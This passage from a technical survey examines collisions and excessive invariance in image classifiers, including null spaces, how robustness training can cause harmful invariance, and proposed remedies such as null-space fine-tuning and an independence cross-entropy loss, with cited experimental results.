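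| Stretch-and-Squeeze (Tausani and colleagues) | No match | Any system with a measurable response | Activations only, up to 25,000 test images | Picture from an image generator | Only one unit is held steady |
| CollisionFinder (Benedetti and colleagues) | Equal outputs with constant probability, under stated conditions | Random one-layer networks with inputs of +1 and −1 | All weights, one pass through the input entries | Two lists of signs, not images | Too many outputs for the number of inputs |
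| Newton correction (Atzmon and colleagues, Bradshaw) | No convergence in general, but very fast near a regular solution | Networks with usable gradients and no more outputs to match than inputs | One backward pass per output at each step | Usually close to the image it starts from | Overshooting, or a large change to the image |

With full access to a network, it is sensible to start with the rank test, which takes little computation and can be enough to decide which method to use. If the first layer has usable null directions, the closest null-space image gives an exact match and shows how much of the look-alike remains. If it has none, or if traces of the reference example dominate the result, a gradient search at a later layer has more possible matches to find, and Newton's method may then remove the remaining difference.

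This order is based on the mathematics of the methods, because apparently no one has run the exact constructions and the heuristic searches on the same network with the same pairs of images. Ozbulak and colleagues describe earlier heuristics but do not compare directly with them in their main results. Jacobsen and colleagues used both an exact and a heuristic method, but on different networks. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Level Set Traversal with feature matching on ResNet-50, but only to see whether confidence stayed high along straight paths.

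DeiT-Tiny would suit a direct comparison of the null-space construction and gradient search, since both work on it. For each pair of photographs, one could compute the closest null-space image and run a gradient search for the same logits from the same look-alike. The null-space image should match those logits more closely, but the search could end closer to the look-alike because equal logits are a weaker requirement. No one has measured how large that difference would be or whether people would see it.

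## Judging whether a collision is a fault and training against it

A collision proves that a network ignores the difference between two inputs, but ignoring a difference can be correct. For example, a classifier should give the same answer when a photograph gets slightly darker or the dog in it moves a few pixels to the left. Researchers disagree about whether a large null space is a problem. Ozbulak and colleagues treat it as a possible security risk, while Liu and colleagues train vision transformers to ignore more changes and report that this makes them more robust.

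### Does nullity measure risk?

Ozbulak and colleagues accept that a collision can be good or bad, depending on whether the object remains recognisable, but they still propose using the counts in their nullity table to compare how vulnerable networks are to adversarial examples. Nobody knows yet whether the counts predict vulnerability. Ozbulak and colleagues left the question to future work in their 2022 preprint and still describe it as a planned study in their 2026 article.

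The counts rank models differently. The compact DeiT-Tiny looks safer than ViT-Large by total nullity but riskier by first-layer nullity. First-layer nullity also barely distinguishes robust networks from ordinary ones, since it is only slightly lower in the adversarially trained ResNet-18 checkpoints than in the standard one.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a weak link between sensitivity to small changes and invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a linear classifier's sensitivity depends on the largest singular value of its matrix, while its invariance depends on the smallest one and the null space. The functions f(x, y) = x and f(x, y) = 100x both ignore y, so both have nullity 1. But a change of 0.01 in x moves the first output by 0.01 and the second by 1. Moving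 along a null direction doesn't change the output, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants to change the prediction.

Ignored directions can still be harmful if the task depends on them. In one of the paper's examples, points in 500 dimensions lie on one of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Those 10 usually account for only about 1% of the distance, so the classifier is almost perfect on test data. Yet a change of about 0.7 in these coordinates moves a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the output. Ignoring them is a fault because the label depends on every coordinate. The 576 directions that DeiT-Tiny ignores in each patch might be harmless if they hold only fine texture.

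### Training a transformer to ignore more

Liu and colleagues take the opposite view, that a null space protects a network because changes inside it have no effect. They try to extend this protection to the encoder, the stack of attention layers that processes the patch embeddings (the first layer's outputs). Because the encoder is non-linear, they define an approximate null space. A noise vector belongs to this space if adding it to the patch embeddings changes the class probabilities by at most ε, averaged over many images.

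They first checked that such vectors exist, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Noise learned on about 9,500 images had little effect on the predictions for about 4,000 others. Shuffling the entries of the noise, which preserves its length but not its direction, damaged the predictions badly.

The fine-tuning procedure is:

1. Start with large random noise and reduce its average effect on the output by gradient descent, stopping as soon as the effect falls below ε = 0.03.
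2. Add this noise to the patch embeddings of the training images, and train the network to give the correct labels anyway.
3. Generate new noise every 40 training steps, and continue for one pass through ImageNet.

The table gives results for ViT-S, the smaller of their two main models. All rows show the percentage of correct answers except the last, which shows an error score, so lower is better. FGSM is a one-step attack on the network under test, and DamageNet is a set of ready-made adversarial images. The last column shows results for a standard form of adversarial training.

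| Test | Before | Null-space noise | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.79 | 25.95 | 23.18 | 39.37 |
| DamageNet | 29.82 | 32.43 | 29.61 | 49.91 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 62.51 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 58.88 |
| Sketches | 14.26 | 25.67 | 14.77 | 21.36 |
| Corrupted images (error score) | 71.13 | 55.98 | 54.68 | 81.74 |

Accuracy on ordinary test images also rose, from 74.19% to 77.47%. The average over all 11 tests rose from 26.54 to 34.45 for ViT-S and from 34.01 to 39.39 for the larger ViT-B. A ViT-B that had already had another kind of robustness training gained almost nothing, from 43.41 to 43.61.

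Random noise achieved about 77% of the improvement against FGSM and did slightly better on corrupted images, so those gains depend little on the null space. The direction of the noise mattered much more for sketches and new photographs, where random noise hardly helped. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same extra time without noise, which would show how much of the gain came from the additional training.

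*Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* (2026) proposes something close to the random-noise version, adding noise of equal strength in every direction after the patch embedding. It argues that noise added to the pixels would be stronger in some directions than in others when it reaches the encoder. If P is the embedding matrix, pixel noise of equal strength in every direction has a covariance proportional to PPᵀ after the embedding, and any part of the noise in the null space of P is lost.

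### Why the two positions don't conflict

Ozbulak and colleagues construct collisions from pixel changes that leave the patch embeddings unchanged. Liu and colleagues' noise changes the embeddings, so any pixel change that produced it would lie at least partly outside the first layer's null space. The fine-tuning objective adjusts the encoder, but the first layer of ViT-S has fewer units than inputs, so it keeps a large null space whatever its weights are. The improvement in robustness therefore doesn't show that a large first-layer nullity is safe or count against reducing it.

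Liu and colleagues also didn't ask whether the enlarged approximate null space includes changes that people would notice. In all their tests, the correct answer is the image's class before the attack or corruption. A network that ignores more changes can do better on such tests even if it also ignores some changes that matter.

### How robustness training can cause harmful invariance

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust to small changes, but it is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) use it as the extreme case of a network that resists attacks by ignoring its input. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel white if its brightness is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and black otherwise. This step removes most small changes, but it also removes strokes drawn in dark grey. A picture that people read as a 4 can therefore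 become identical to a picture of a 1, which makes the two an exact collision.

Ordinary robustness training carries the same risk. It trains the network to give each training image's label to every image within a distance ε of it. Let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. If ε is larger than ε*, the network is trained to mislabel some images. If ε is smaller, the network may remain sensitive to larger changes that people consider unimportant, such as shifting the picture sideways.

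A better distance would solve this only if it always placed images of the same class closer to each other than to images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

An experiment on MNIST demonstrated the problem. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it, changing no pixel by more than a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

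One classifier had a certified defence. Its designers had proved that it labels 87% of the test images correctly and that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters those labels. On the 100 automatic images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time, according to the detailed results (the introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

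The proof is correct, because the predictions stayed the same, as guaranteed. The disagreement comes almost entirely from people changing their answers. They changed 37% of the labels in one set and 88% in the other, leaving 63% and 12% unchanged.

Undefended networks agreed with people more often than defended ones on the images that people relabelled. At a limit of 0.4, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people on 51% of them, compared with 8% for a defended model that binarises its input. At a limit of 0.3, the figures were 33% for the ResNet-18 and 0% for a model adversarially trained at that limit. These sets are small, with about 37 and 21 images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models with increasing limits and found that agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and that even a model trained at a limit of 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended one did.

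### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

The certified classifier does well on the standard test set, even though a network that resists such large changes should make obvious mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the true label is the sign of a number x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is 1 or −1. It has the same sign as x₁ in 95% of the collected data, but the two are almost unrelated in the wider world.

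A change of up to 0.99 in each number can reverse the sign of x₁ but not x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore 95% accurate on the collected data, even under attack, assuming the attack never changes the true label. That assumption is false because reversing the sign of x₁ changes the label, and this classifier's prediction will not change with it.

MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the dataset may contain many such shortcuts. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images weakens these shortcuts. Models that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

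It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels out of 255, while the adversarially trained networks in the Level Set Traversal experiments were trained to withstand changes of only 4 levels. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16 levels makes a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and they suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences designed to withstand changes of 32 levels are already too invariant.

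Adversarial training can also have the opposite effect on hidden features. It made Feather and colleagues' metamers easier for people to recognise, and *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* found that images with different content but nearly the same features are hard to find for robust networks. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction, because they studied the predicted class under limited changes, while these results concern features and allow changes of any size. A network can therefore keep the same predicted class when a limited change to an image should alter it, and still have features that reflect what people see.

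### What a remedy could achieve

Training can influence which images collide at the logits, but no training method can remove these collisions, because an ImageNet classifier maps 150,528 input values to only 1,000 logits. If 1,000 numbers could hold everything people use to identify an object, the logits could in principle record all of it, and only images that people also find alike would still collide. A remedy should therefore be judged by whether the images that still collide look alike to people.

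### The independence cross-entropy loss

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) trace harmful collisions to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. If one clue is enough to identify the class, the network can minimize this loss without using any others.

Suppose every training image of a digit has one extra pixel at its edge, whose position indicates the class. An invertible network could base its logits on this pixel alone and encode the digit's shape in the nuisance variables, the outputs it does not use for classification. Changing a 3 into a 5 without moving the pixel would then leave the logits unchanged.

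Their remedy is a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables. For an image with correct class y, the loss is

L = −log p_s(y) + log p_n(y),

where p_s(y) is the probability that the logits give to the correct class and p_n(y) is the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to it. Training works as follows:

1. The nuisance classifier adjusts its weights to raise L, which means predicting the label as well as it can.
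2. The main network adjusts its weights to lower L. It has to make the logits more accurate and the nuisance variables less informative.
3. An additional term pushes the nuisance variables towards a simple distribution in which they are independent of the logits.

An invertible network can't discard information, so class information removed from the nuisance variables has to go into the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the nuisance variables end up with no information about the label, the logits contain all the information about it. This still holds on new data that lacks some of the clues, as long as the nuisance variables don't become informative about the label again.

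On MNIST, the new loss left the main classifier's test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39% after ordinary training. A classifier trained afterwards on the nuisance variables was wrong 27.70% of the time, compared with 0.34% after ordinary training. Guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the nuisance variables still contain a good deal of class information and the theorem's condition does not hold exactly, although Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they have removed most of that information.

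They also repeated metameric sampling, which swaps the nuisance variables of two images. In their examples for the new loss, the swap changes only the digit's style and no longer turns it into another digit.

Jacobsen and colleagues also ran a test with two altered versions of MNIST, one with the telltale pixel and one with a different background texture for each class. At test time, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random, so a network had to rely on the digit itself. The table gives the error rates.

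| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The improvements that Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise, about 38 and 28 percentage points, are relative to the ResNet. Compared with the same invertible network trained in the ordinary way, the loss reduced the error by about 22 and 14 points, still a substantial gain, but the network misclassified most of the digits with shuffled textures.

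The loss changes which images collide but not how many dimensions they occupy, since the network has as many nuisance variables as before. On the task with two spheres, collisions between the classes are unavoidable, so training can at best make them unlikely. The published results for the loss cover only MNIST and its variants. An ordinary classifier would also need another way to access the information it discards.

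### Separating units and shrinking null spaces

Li and colleagues suggest shrinking the regions of colliding inputs by penalising units whose weights point in nearly the same direction. They didn't test this, but a two-unit layer shows how it could help. If both weight vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the weight matrix has singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With c = 0.99, the smaller one is 0.1, so an input change of length 1 along the corresponding singular direction moves the pre-activations by only 0.1. With perpendicular weights, the same change moves them by 1. Penalising only similar directions makes sense, because pairs of units with exactly opposite weights help to make a ReLU layer injective.

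However, the penalty doesn't add units, so a layer as narrow as the first one in Li and colleagues' MNIST network would keep a large null space. The penalty also doesn't depend on which changes people notice, so a smaller region could still contain both a 7 and something that isn't a 7.

Ozbulak and colleagues propose reducing nullity through careful initialisation, structured pruning, spectral normalisation or weight decay, also without testing them. Most of these seem unlikely to work on the first layer:

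- Random initialisation from a continuous distribution already gives the lowest possible nullity, with probability 1.
- Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, and rescaling a matrix leaves its null space unchanged.
- Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which does nothing to keep small singular values away from zero.
- Pruning units deletes rows of the matrix. Deleting the second row of the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) raises its nullity from 1 to 2. Pruning can lower the nullity of the next layer, which then has fewer inputs.

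A penalty that keeps the rows of the first layer's weight matrix nearly perpendicular could remove accidental null directions, such as the 13 reported for ViT-Base. Removing DeiT-Tiny's 576 null directions would require at least 768 units in its first layer instead of 192. Collisions would still occur later in the network, as they do at the final split of the fully invertible network.

Making the rest of the network larger may not help either. *Learning Representation for Bayesian Optimization with Collision-free Regularization* (2022) penalizes feature collisions in networks that guide a search for good designs. In tests on four tasks, with layers of up to 5,000 units, larger networks often had no fewer collisions. Even the models with the lowest test error had significant collisions.

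### Giving unrecognisable images their own class

Many constructed collisions look like noise, and an ordinary classifier has to assign noise to one of its classes. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) adds an extra class for images that show nothing in particular. In its toy example, a network distinguishes two simple patterns in a three-dimensional input space, which is small enough to test on a grid. With ordinary training, the two patterns' classes cover the whole space. Training with uniform noise as examples of the extra class shrinks both regions, and the extra class covers the rest.

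This could help with a photograph hidden under null-space noise only if training changed the first layer, since the later layers receive the same numbers with and without the noise. It also doesn't directly address collisions between two recognisable images, because neither belongs in the extra class.

### Testing a defence against collisions

Researchers still mostly report results for recent defences on small-change attacks. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) studies two weaknesses. Images that look identical can have very different representations, and unrelated images can have the same one. The paper's defence reaches 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples without fine-tuning, but that kind of score doesn't show whether unrelated images still collide.

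A fair test has to build new collisions for each defended network. Borji reports that, in the first evaluation of large-change attacks on ImageNet, the attacks transferred between architectures much less well than ordinary adversarial examples. A defended network could therefore appear to resist collisions made for another network even if the defence did nothing.

Testing only changes chosen in advance, such as rotations, can also be misleading. Tausani and colleagues ran their search on 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The images it found altered the units' activations much less than the most extreme standard image transformations did, which suggests that the search is better than a fixed list at finding changes that have little effect on a unit's activation.

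If a search finds no collisions at the logits, the search has failed, since a counting argument proves that they exist. A more useful measure is how often people label the constructed image differently from the reference example. To evaluate a remedy, researchers could train the same network with and without it, run the same search on both and ask people to label the results. Apparently no one has done this for null-space fine-tuning, the independence cross-entropy loss or the separation of units.
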